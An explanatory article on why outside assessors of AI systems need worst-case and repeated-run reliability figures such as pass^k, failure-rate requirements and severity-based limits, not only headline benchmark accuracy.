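# Reporting worst-case performance, not only average accuracy, to outside assessors of AI systems

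## What an accuracy figure tells an outsider and what it leaves out

Developers usually describe how well an AI system works by giving its score on a benchmark, a standardized test with a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. The most common score is headline accuracy, a single average over all test items that gives the share the system answered correctly. A developer who writes that a model "scores 92%" is reporting headline accuracy.

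Many people who depend on these scores are outside assessors, who must judge a system they did not build. A hospital may be choosing a tool that summarizes patient records, an insurer may be pricing cover for the hospital, and a regulator may be deciding whether to allow the tool on the market. Regulators increasingly rely on benchmarks. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 critical studies, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) expect benchmarks to play a significant part in showing that high-risk systems meet the EU AI Act's requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

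An outside assessor normally accepts a system only if it keeps a named kind of failure within a stated limit under named conditions. The hospital might require that, with its own records and its own staff typing the requests, no more than one summary in 1,000 omits a drug allergy. An assessor cannot tell from a score of 92% whether the tool meets that limit, because of how evaluators compute the score.

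### How a test run becomes one number

The procedure differs little from one area of AI to another, as Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*. The evaluator takes a fixed set of items and gives the system each one, usually once. A grader, which may be a person or a program, compares each answer with a reference answer and records 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The evaluator then averages. With N items and a score sᵢ for item i,

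accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

so 460 correct answers out of 500 give 92%.

The average gives every item the same weight, even if some failures matter more than others. Burnell and colleagues give the example of BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, where a task about understanding sports counts as much toward the overall score as one about causal reasoning. The average also depends on which items the evaluator included. Adding easy items raises the score even though the system has not changed.

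The 92% is a point estimate, a single best guess of the system's average success rate on items of this kind. Another 500 items from the same source would have given a slightly different number, so a careful evaluator adds a confidence interval, the range of values that are plausible given the test results. For 460 correct out of 500, the usual 95% interval runs from about 89% to 94%.

A narrow interval shows only that the test has measured the average precisely, though readers often take it as a sign of a dependable system. With a million items, an evaluator could estimate the average to within a tenth of a percentage point and still not know whether the failures are clustered. To find out, an assessor needs the distribution of results across items, groups of users or repeated attempts. A worst-case figure describes the bad end of that distribution, and readers can interpret it only if the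 report states what the worst was taken over. For example, a system can do well on "worst of twelve hospitals" and badly on "worst of five attempts", or the reverse.

Average accuracy can stay nearly the same while results on individual items change considerably. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) examined 32 comparisons in which other researchers had added irrelevant text to benchmark items. The median net change in score was under one percentage point, but when gains and losses on individual items were added together instead of cancelling out, the median change was nearly seven points. The comparisons share items and related models, so they amount to one dataset rather than 32 independent confirmations, but they are enough to establish that this can happen.

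### Two systems with the same score

Suppose a company processes 1,000 invoices a day, a tenth of them handwritten, and can buy either of two systems that are both 90% accurate. The fixed-failure system reads every typed invoice correctly and every handwritten one incorrectly. The random-failure system has a one-in-ten chance of misreading any invoice, typed or handwritten, and each attempt is independent of earlier ones.

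| | Fixed-failure system | Random-failure system |
|---|---|---|
| Headline accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Failures per 1,000 invoices | 100 | about 100 |
| Invoices that fail in both of two runs | 100 | about 10 |
| Invoices that fail in only one of two runs | 0 | about 180 |
| Failures left once staff handle the handwritten invoices | 0 | about 90 |

The last row matters most to the buyer. With the fixed-failure system, the company can send handwritten invoices to its staff and let the software handle the other 900 without error. With the random-failure system, nothing about an invoice marks it as likely to go wrong, so the company must either check all 1,000 or accept about 100 errors a day. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), submitted to the US standards agency NIST, researchers at Princeton University likewise argued that targeted mitigation is possible when failures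 fall on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, but not when they change from run to run.

The company can reduce the random-failure system's errors by running each invoice three times and taking the majority answer. The error rate then falls from 10% to 2.8%, since at least two of the three attempts must go wrong. Voting doesn't help the fixed-failure system, which gets the same invoices wrong every time. It also triples the cost and works only where an attempt has no lasting effect, so it is unsuitable for a system that issues a refund on each attempt. Evaluators can tell the two systems apart by measuring the chance that every one of several attempts succeeds, written pass^k, which cannot be calculated from a single-attempt score.

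Real systems fall somewhere between these two invented examples. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on questions that mortgage officers ask about bank statements and loan applications. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro had nearly equal overall scores, 80.8 and 80.7, on F1, a measure that gives partial credit for partly correct lists. Gemini led 96.7 to 76.1 on questions that ask for a list of accounts, but DeepSeek led 79.7 to 72.2 on questions that ask for a list of transactions. Only about 20 of the 188 test cases concern accounts, so the size of the first gap is uncertain. Still, a lender that mostly needs account checks would choose badly if it treated the two models as interchangeable.

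In the same study, Toles and colleagues tested whether errors repeat by building two sets of documents for each question and its intended answer. If failures were purely random, an error on the first set would not change the chance of an error on the second. Instead, an error on the first set made an error on the second 10.7 times as likely for Gemini, and between 3.0 and 6.8 times as likely for the other models. Errors therefore cluster on particular questions, as they do for the fixed-failure system, although these ratios alone do not establish that the models get those questions wrong every time.

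Clustering of errors helps a buyer only if the buyer can recognize the cluster beforehand. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated very large numbers of school arithmetic problems by varying the names and numbers in fixed templates, and tested three small models on them. In three cases, a single value accounted for 81% to 86% of a model's errors on a template. One model, for example, failed mostly when the problem contained the fraction 2/7. Someone buying a tutoring product would not think to avoid that fraction. A buyer who knows only the average accuracy can't avoid such errors any more than random ones, even if the model fails on the same problems every time.

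### Why the gap is wider for outsiders

A developer who publishes an accuracy figure of 92% also has the item-level data that every benchmark run produces: the content of each item, the test conditions, the response and its score. With these data, the developer can read the 40 failures, notice that most involve scanned pages, and rerun the test to see whether the same 40 items fail again.

Outside assessors rarely get item-level results. According to the position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), evaluators routinely discard them after computing the average. Burnell and colleagues cite an older analysis, published in 2018, in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. Sharing is feasible, since the position paper's archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items. Without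 such data, an assessor can take the reported result on trust or pay to recreate it, which becomes more expensive as systems and benchmarks grow.

An assessor with access to the developer's files would still lack the evidence that only the user can collect. In Reynolds's example of a law firm, the developer knows the exact version of the model, the test items, the prompts and the failures found so far. Only the firm can sample the requests it receives, observe how its lawyers review drafts and record whether a mistake reached a client. Neither can trace the whole path from test score to consequence, so the assessor needs the developer to provide item-level results and to give notice whenever the model or the software around it changes.

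The second difficulty is that the benchmark's designers did not have the assessor's requirement in mind. Some vendors advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucination (invented or unsupported statements) because the tools drew on trusted legal databases. Reynolds cites a later evaluation in which products from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The vendors had inferred how the finished product would behave from how one component worked.

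The ranking of models by accuracy carries over well from one dataset to another, at least in image recognition. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot to differ as much as possible from ImageNet, trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and got the same ranking. The accuracy figures did not carry over, and *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that they don't even between similar datasets. A stable ranking is useful to developers, who often mainly want to know which model is better. But a requirement sets a level of accuracy, and a model that reaches that level on one dataset may not reach it on another.

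The remaining failures can still matter when models exceed 99.9% accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' results on one arithmetic template, with the majority of 16 attempts taken as the answer, two models both passed that mark, but one failed on 0.0254% of problems and the other on 0.0614%. Over a million problems, that is about 250 failures against about 610. Reliability can also improve more slowly than accuracy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability had improved only slightly while accuracy climbed. They used two benchmarks and acknowledge that the make-up of the combined score is a matter of judgment, so the size of the lag is open to dispute.

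### Earlier proposals and the meaning of reliability

In *FactSheets*, a proposal from IBM Research, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) argued that suppliers of AI services should publish something like a supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which manufacturers in industries such as telecommunications state that a product meets a standard and give the evidence. Their reason was that the data scientists who build a service usually know far more about it than the developers who buy it. They also argued that standards should set the metrics and test conditions, because a supplier free to choose them may pick the ones that make the service look good. They wanted suppliers to report each metric separately for the categories of user that matter to the buyer.

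On MortarBench, the choice of metric determines which model ranks first. Gemini leads by a tenth of a point on F1, but DeepSeek leads 78.0 to 77.1 when only fully correct answers count, so either company could truthfully advertise first place.

The FactSheets proposal was voluntary and left the testing to the supplier. Precise enough rules were meant to let buyers reproduce the results, which would avoid compulsory testing by third parties. Common rules have been slow to arrive. In the summer of 2026, NIST was still collecting comments on a first draft of templates for public AI documentation, as the American National Standards Institute reported in *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026).

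Burnell and colleagues, writing in *Science*, described what average accuracy hides. Their best-known example is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy but was wrong for 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. In another case, an AI system for breast cancer screening did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that replaced its radiologists because of the overall result would have missed those cancers. It would have needed the case-by-case results to see that using both the system and the radiologists would catch them.

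They ask evaluators to break results down by the features that affect performance, to build benchmarks that vary those features systematically, and to release the result for every item with a description of it. They concede that labelling items takes labour, that small slices of data can show differences due only to chance, and that some records are too private to publish. For private records, Reynolds would accept an independent auditor or a secure test environment instead of open release, as long as somebody outside the company can check the claim at issue.

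The outside assessor is asking about reliability. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, defines reliability as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure," over a given period and under given conditions. The definition comes from an international standard, ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022. NIST is revising the framework, but the changes it lists from the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan concern references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change, and do not alter this definition.

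Headline accuracy falls short of that definition on nearly every count. "As required" needs a stated requirement, and a benchmark has only an answer key. "Without failure" applies to each occasion of use, whereas accuracy is an average that includes failures. The period may be a year of daily work, but the test was one attempt per item. The operating conditions are the users, inputs, tools and surroundings in which the system is meant to work, and the test used its own conditions instead. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, conclude that a claim of reliability holds only if it comes with a definition of failure, a specification of the operating conditions and documented evidence.

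How much of this matters depends on what the system will do. The Princeton researchers suggest that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person who reviews its work but not to act alone. So the assessor starts with the requirement, then chooses a figure that shows whether the system meets it. Measurement then covers each way a worst case can arise: repeated attempts, changed or hostile conditions, groups the system serves badly, and rare or severe failures. Finally, the assessor reads the supplier's report, checks its figures and decides.

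## Stating the requirement before choosing the figure

Engineers who build safety controls for industrial plants write requirements that can be tested. IEC (2022), the international body for electrical standards, gives an example in an overview of IEC 61508, its standard for electronic safety controls. To keep a pressure vessel from rupturing, a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, and the control must cut the risk by a factor of 150. Anyone with a stopwatch and a pressure gauge can check whether the valve opened in time in a given trial.

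Poor requirements cause failures. The same overview includes a study of 34 incidents involving control systems, mostly in chemical plants and machinery, which traced 44% to the specification and 15% to design and implementation. The sample is small and unrelated to AI, but an AI buyer can also write a poor requirement by asking for a tool that is "highly accurate". NIST's draft method for assessing AI, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), builds each assessment from the organization's own objectives.

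### The parts of a requirement

The hospital that wants a tool for summarizing patient records might write its requirement like this:

> When clinical staff request a summary of a record in the hospital's own system, the tool may omit a recorded drug allergy from no more than 1 in 1,000 summaries, counted before anyone reviews them. The supplier must show this with 95% confidence.

The requirement's wording specifies what counts as a failure, the operating conditions, the unit for counting failures, the tolerable failure rate and the confidence required. The hospital also has to decide how severe the failure is, because that determines how low the rate must be.

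The failure needs to be defined carefully. If the record lists a penicillin allergy and the summary mentions "a reaction to antibiotics", a grader needs to know whether that counts as an omission, and the hospital should settle such cases before testing starts. Failure is harder to define for an agent, an AI system that takes actions as well as giving answers. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller was the account holder, so nobody was harmed, but they still count this as a violation because anyone who guessed a reference could get past the check the same way.

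Pan and colleagues would also count unauthorized actions and privacy breaches as failures, whatever the final result. They count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person. An assessor who adopts this rule needs a second limit, on how often the system hands work back, because otherwise a tool that declines every request would have a perfect record.

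Errors of different severity need separate limits. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, and the other has permanently deleted shared documents. Similarly, the hospital could accept a misspelled ward name in 1 summary out of 50 but allow an allergy error in no more than 1 in 1,000.

The operating conditions listed by Pan and colleagues include users, inputs, tools, the changes the operator expects and any hostile behavior the system must withstand. Test evidence holds only while those conditions stay materially the same, so the requirement should also list the changes that trigger a new test, such as a new model version or a new records system.

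The choice of unit can change the meaning of a rate. Suppose that 15% of the hospital's patients have a recorded drug allergy, so that 3,000 of 20,000 summaries could contain the error. A tool that omits the allergy from 20 summaries meets the limit of 1 in 1,000 summaries, but it fails 1 in 150 of the patients the requirement is meant to protect. The hospital and the supplier can use either unit as long as they both use the same one. The calculations below use all summaries.

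The hospital should compare its limit with the upper confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate compatible with the test results at the chosen confidence level. Even if a trial of 100 summaries found no omissions, that bound would be almost 3%.

### From a rate to a number of failures

A failure rate is easier to judge once the assessor multiplies it by the amount of work:

expected failures = failure rate × number of cases

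At a failure rate of 0.1%, a tool that handles 20,000 cases a month averages 20 failures a month, or 240 a year. If failures are independent, the monthly count will vary by chance, falling between 12 and 29 in about 19 months out of 20. A contract that caps failures at 20 in any month would therefore penalize a tool that exactly meets the 0.1% limit in more than four months out of ten. If the contract allowed no failures, the rate would have to drop to about 1 in 390,000 for the tool to have a 95% chance of complying in a given month.

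At the same 0.1% failure rate, a customer who submits 200 cases a year has about an 18% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18). An insurer that pays per affected customer needs that number more than the monthly total.

For an agent that works through a chain of steps, the assessor has to get from the reliability of a step to the reliability of the whole task. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and steps fail independently,

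chance that the whole task succeeds = pⁿ

An agent that must complete fifty steps, each 99% reliable, will finish the task about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). To finish 99% of such tasks, it could fail on only about one step in 5,000.

The formula depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. The share of tasks that succeed could be as high as 99% if the failures all fall in the same few tasks, or as low as 50% if no two fall in the same task. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and conclude that multiplying the reliabilities of components is invalid in that case. Some agents also notice and repair mistakes. An assessor should therefore ask for the success rate on complete tasks and use the formula only as a rough check on claims about single steps.

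Calculating a failure rate requires a record of exposure, the amount of use in which failures could have occurred. Depending on the system, exposure might mean miles driven, hours of work or calls to a software tool. Pan and colleagues complain that operators of AI systems rarely record it. If a supplier reports three incidents for last year, assessors can't calculate a failure rate unless they also know how much customers used the product.

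### Which worst case the requirement concerns

Once the requirement is on paper, the assessor can see which kind of worst case it involves.

| "Worst" over | Kind of requirement | Figure that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | The same request must succeed every time, such as a refund that the policy allows | pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed |
| Wordings and faults | The system must keep working when users phrase a request differently or a connected tool times out | Lowest accuracy across a stated set of rewordings and faults |
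| Groups and sites | No group of patients and no clinic may get much worse results than the rest | Worst-group accuracy |
| An attacker's choices | Someone who tries to cause a failure must not succeed within stated limits | Share of attackers who succeed with a given access and number of attempts |
| Severity | Rare failures must not do more than a stated amount of harm | Failure rate in the gravest class, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst stated fraction of cases |

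Suppose the hospital's tool omits 20 allergies in 20,000 summaries, exactly at the limit. The children's ward accounts for 1,000 of the summaries and 10 of the omissions. Its failure rate is 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 1,900 for the rest of the hospital. If the hospital wants the limit to hold on every ward, it has to write "on every ward" into the requirement and ask for a figure for each ward.

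One objection is that the absolute worst case of any open-ended system is total failure. A chatbot accepts any text, and with enough effort somebody will find one that makes it fail. Every product would then have a worst-case score of zero, and the score would be useless for choosing between them.

Engineers don't use "worst case" to mean everything that could possibly happen. In its guidance on aircraft systems, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration expects manufacturers to consider turbulence, lightning and precipitation. It limits the severity of those conditions to the levels in certification standards and past practice, so manufacturers don't have to show that an airliner would survive every conceivable storm.

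An assessor of an AI system can set similar bounds, and should do so rather than leave it to the supplier. For a deliberate attack, the requirement might cover attempts by a member of the public who can use only the chat window and has 100 tries. For changes in wording, it might cover requests that the hospital's staff have typed in the past year.

Bounds leave some cases uncovered, and for agents there may be many. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent can meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed when designing it, so there is no fixed set of demands for calculating a failure rate. Aviation has a similar problem. The FAA says that emergency evacuations vary too much for anyone to put a probability on the related failures, so for some evacuation equipment it asks for particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead. The hospital could do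 the same by giving its summarizing tool permission to read records but not change them, so that no input can lead the tool to alter one.

### When the average or the best case is the right figure

Some requirements do concern the average. If errors are numerous, small, independent and reversible, the buyer cares about their total cost, which the average determines. Suppose a retailer uses a model to categorize 20,000 products a month, 5% of the assignments are wrong, and each error costs $2 to correct. The retailer should expect to spend $2,000 a month on corrections, and chance will seldom move the total by more than about $120. The retailer gains little from knowing which product the model handles worst.

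If a software update puts every toy in the wrong category on the same day, the errors aren't independent, and the monthly average won't help the retailer prepare for that day. An assessor who isn't sure whether errors are independent can ask for daily figures and look for days with unusually many errors. Errors that nobody can undo, such as deleted files or payments to a closed account, need their own limit even if they are as rare as other errors.

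The best case is the right figure when the question is whether a model could do something dangerous. A government that wants to know whether a model can break into a protected network cares about its most successful attempt, because an attacker can discard the rest. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts may seem barely capable of the task, but someone who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. Evaluators call the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds pass@k. It rises as k increases, whereas pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, falls, so pass@k is the wrong figure for a supplier to quote as evidence of dependability.

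NIST's draft guidance on benchmark testing, as quoted in the *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, states that high-stakes assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". The best case can also matter for ordinary products. Rabanser and colleagues mention brainstorming tools, where varied output is useful and a model that gave the same ideas every time would be consistent but of little help. A user who keeps one idea out of twenty cares about the quality of the best one.

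### How engineers set failure targets by consequence

Aviation ties the tolerable rate directly to severity. The FAA's guidance has a class for failures with no effect on safety, which carry no probability limit, and four classes above it:

| Severity of the failure | Effect on people other than the flight crew | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
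| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The figure of one in a billion comes from dividing a larger allowance. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the overall objective is less than one accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each condition gets a hundredth of that allowance. A hospital that plans to run ten AI tools could likewise divide its tolerance for serious errors among them, instead of judging each tool as if it were the only one.

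The FAA treats these numbers as guidelines. Meeting them counts as evidence for a design but may not be enough, and a calculation alone is generally insufficient to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates it to be. AI assessors could adopt that rule unchanged. If omitting one allergy from the summary can kill a patient, the prescribing doctor should also be able to see that allergy somewhere else.

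Engineers in industrial control set safety targets as reductions in risk. Under IEC 61508, they estimate how often an accident would happen without a safety function, decide what rate people would tolerate, and require the function to reduce the first rate to the second. In IEC's example, a safety function that cuts risk by a factor of 80 reduces an accident that would kill one person from about once every ten years to once every 800 years. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL 1 function cuts risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and each higher level multiplies that range by ten, up to 10,000 to 100,000 for SIL 4.

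For a function that seldom has to act, SIL 4 therefore allows a failure rate between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of the times it is needed. Rabanser and colleagues instead put SIL 4 below 1 in 100,000, and guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives a limit of 1 in a million. The IEC ranges match neither figure, so an assessor who wants to borrow a target should take it from the IEC standard.

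The unit needs the same care. HSE explains that engineers use the chance of failure per demand only for functions that have to act no more than once a year, and dangerous failures per hour for busier ones. A tool that writes 20,000 summaries a month is in the busier group. At that volume, the hospital's limit of 1 in 1,000 allows an omission about every day and a half, which is more than 25 times the hourly rate that the FAA allows for a single minor failure condition on an aircraft. The settings differ too much for that comparison to determine the hospital's limit, but it gives a sense of how lenient 99.9% can be at high volume.

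How far such targets apply to AI is unsettled. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the classical calculation needs an agreed definition of failure, a known pattern of use and fixed operating conditions, and that AI agents currently have none of these. They propose measuring behavior now and working toward formal targets later. But an assessor buying a tool for one task can specify all three for that task in a written requirement.

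Even in aviation, not all the evidence comes from counting failures. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, and it then lets manufacturers rely on disciplined development methods, with more rigor where a failure would do more harm. AI assessors can adopt aviation's practice of setting stricter limits for worse consequences more easily than they can adopt its billion-to-one figures.

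### When no person reviews the output

The limit also depends on how much people review the system's output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that systems should be more reliable when they get less human review. When a person reads, edits and approves each output, an inconsistent suggestion is an annoyance, and they credit this review for the wide use of AI coding assistants despite imperfect reliability. When an AI customer service agent issues a refund by itself, its output is the final action, so every failure affects someone.

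According to HSE's guidance, engineers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed plant will fail to respond correctly to a problem 1 time in 10. With exceptional care over training, instructions and alarms, they may claim 1 in 100 at best. If the hospital's reviewers also miss 1 omission in 10, 2 of the 20 omissions each month will get past them. A tool used without reviewers would have to fail a tenth as often, on 1 summary in 10,000, to give the same protection.

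By the same arithmetic, 90% accuracy may be too low even when somebody reviews the work. An agent that handles 20,000 tasks a month and fails on 10% of them produces 2,000 failures, and reviewers who miss 1 in 10 let 200 through. That may be tolerable for draft emails, but hardly for tasks that involve allergies.

HSE's figure may also overstate how reliable the reviewer of an AI system is. A plant operator usually has an alarm to respond to, but a clinician reading a fluent summary does not. Nothing on the page looks wrong when the summary omits something, so the clinician can find the omission only by going back to the record. The tool's errors and the clinician's may not be independent either, since a badly organized record could mislead both.

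The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. It instead asks manufacturers to verify that the aircraft will give a warning, that the crew will recognize it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. The hospital could similarly ask whether reviewers see the original record beside the summary and have time to compare the two. It could also plant omissions in summaries awaiting review and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch only half, review only halves the failure rate, and the hospital should set the limit for the tool accordingly.

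## Repeated runs and whether the system succeeds every time

An AI system can give different answers to the same request, some correct and some wrong. An outside assessor cannot tell how often this happens from a score based on a single run of each task. The evaluator has to repeat the tasks and summarize the results with a formula that fits the requirement.

### Why the same request can get different answers

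A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so in principle the same request should always get the same answer.

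A model's output may vary between runs even at temperature zero. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the supplier allowed it, and they attribute the remaining variation to rounding and to the way servers share out work. Computers round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice, for a total of 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep many more digits, but a model performs an enormous number of additions. Their order can change from one run to the next because servers process requests in batches whose size depends on traffic, and because the parallel parts of a chip don't always work in the same sequence.

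Most of these differences are too small to affect the answer. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a change in a late decimal place can change which one ranks first. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the two answers can diverge from that point. An agent may then open a different file or call a different tool, and one run may succeed while the other fails.

Customers can't set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, and Rabanser and colleagues ran these models with the suppliers' defaults. Changes in the system's environment also add variation. A web page may have changed since the last run, or a connected database may still contain a booking that the agent made in the previous run. An evaluator who wants to measure the system alone has to restore the same starting state before every run and make sure that the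 service isn't returning a stored copy of its earlier answer.

Temperature zero is the right setting for an assessor's test only if the product uses it. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may overstate the reliability of models that are most accurate at a higher temperature.

### Calculating pass@k and pass^k

Evaluators summarize repeated runs with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. The "^" stands for a superscript, which is often lost in plain text, so a reader who sees "pass4" in a news report should check which figure it means.

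pass^k comes from τ-bench, a benchmark that Yao and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates customer service. An agent talks with a customer over several turns, looks up records in a database and takes actions such as issuing a refund, changing a booking or processing a cancellation. The measure suits this kind of work because a company gets the same few requests over and over. If its agent handles a valid refund correctly three times out of four, one customer in four is turned away for no reason that anyone could explain.

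To estimate either figure for one task, the evaluator runs the task n times and counts the successes, c. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Both formulas count the ways to choose k of the n recorded runs. There are C(n, k) possible choices, and C(c, k) of them contain only successes, so the second formula gives the share of choices in which every run succeeded. The number of choices with only failures is C(n − c, k), and all the rest have at least one success, so the first formula gives the share of choices with at least one success.

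Suppose a task succeeds in 9 runs out of 10 and the evaluator wants pass^4. Of the 210 ways to choose four runs from ten, 126 avoid the one failure, so pass^4 is 126/210, or 0.60. The table gives both figures for other results.

| Successes in 10 runs | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 |

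With pass@4, a supplier could describe a task that fails half the time as 98% solved.

Raising the observed success rate to the power of k, instead of counting, gives a result that is too high on average, because the observed rate is uncertain. For 9 successes in 10 runs and k = 4, it gives 0.9⁴, or 0.66, compared with 0.60 from counting. The 0.66 would be correct if the true success rate were 0.9, but 0.9 is only an estimate from ten runs.

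Two tosses of a fair coin show this. The true chance of two heads is 0.25. Estimating the rate of heads from the two tosses and squaring it gives 1 a quarter of the time, 0.25 half of the time and 0 a quarter of the time, for an average of 0.375. The counting formula gives 1 if both tosses are heads and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.25. The formula is right on average, but any single estimate can be too low or too high, so the zeros in the table don't mean that four successes in a row are impossible.

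The evaluator needs at least k runs of each task. With exactly k runs, every task scores either 1 or 0. Extra runs make the estimate steadier.

pass@k is a fair description of a product that can tell which of its attempts succeeded. If a coding tool tests each attempt automatically and delivers only one that passes, the customer benefits from the extra attempts, provided that the tests catch the errors that matter. The hospital's summarizing tool has no such check. If three summaries list the penicillin allergy and a fourth leaves it out, nothing in the software marks the fourth as wrong, and the doctor may be reading that one.

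### From one task to a whole benchmark

To calculate pass^k for a whole benchmark, the evaluator estimates it for each task separately and then averages over the tasks. Combining all the runs first gives the wrong answer.

Suppose a retailer tries out a refund agent on 20 kinds of request and runs each one ten times. The agent succeeds every time on 14 kinds of request, nine times out of ten on another 4, and three times out of ten on the last 2. That makes 182 successes in 200 runs, an accuracy of 91%. From the values in the table,

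pass^4 = (14 × 1.00 + 4 × 0.60 + 2 × 0) / 20 = 0.82

If the retailer had only the accuracy and raised it to the fourth power, it would get 0.69. That is too low, because the calculation spreads the 18 failures evenly over all the requests, when 14 of them fall on just two kinds. A supplier who wanted a flattering number could report a pass@4 of 0.98 from the same 200 runs.

The two invoice systems from the first section, both 90% accurate, differ even more. The fixed-failure system always reads the same 90% of invoices correctly, so its pass^8 is 0.90 and would still be 0.90 after a hundred runs. The random-failure system has an independent 10% chance of error on each attempt, so its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 0.43.

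No other system with 90% accuracy can fall outside those two values. If repeated runs of a task are independent,

accuracyᵏ ≤ pass^k ≤ accuracy

The upper limit holds because a system can't succeed at a task eight times in a row more often than it succeeds once. The lower limit applies when the system is equally likely to fail on every task. If failures are concentrated on some tasks, the others have fewer, and the system completes more tasks without an error in all k runs.

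An assessor who knows only that a system is 90% accurate can therefore say that its pass^8 is between 0.43 and 0.90. The item-level results of a single run don't narrow the range, because each invoice has only one result, and a wrong result could come from an invoice that always fails or from one that fails one time in ten. The assessor needs at least a second run of the same invoices to start to tell the two apart.

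The range of possible pass^k values also widens as k grows. At 99% accuracy, pass^8 must be between 0.92 and 0.99, but pass^100 could be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.99. The assessor should therefore choose k to match the requirement. If the retailer expects about eight customers a month to make the same request, pass^8 is the chance that all of them get the right result. Since pass^k never rises with k, a supplier has an incentive to report a small k, and nobody can compare one supplier's pass^4 with another's pass^8.

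A perfect score on a few runs of a task is weak evidence that a system will succeed at that task every time. The random-failure system has a 43% chance of processing the same invoice eight times without an error. If it did, an assessor who tried only that invoice would have no reason to doubt the system.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) applied pass^k to questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* tested 18 models from leading providers on 544 questions that involve skills such as counting objects, basic arithmetic and following formatting instructions. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. Another is what color the third letter of each word on a neon sign is.

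*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes an exam made up of 136 families of four questions. Each family has an original question, called the seed, and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Under the main score, family pass^4, a model gets credit for a family only if all 16 answers, four to each question, are correct. The evaluators collected six answers to each question, and the models could not search the web or run code.

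A single error lowers the score sharply under this rule. Suppose a model answers each of the four questions in a family six times and makes one error. It has given 23 correct answers out of 24, but only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of its six answers to the missed question avoid the error, so its score for that family is 0.33.

On one attempt per question, the top five models scored between 96% and 98%. On family pass^4 they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on one attempt and 92.4% on family pass^4. Faisal also reports family pass^4 scores of 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

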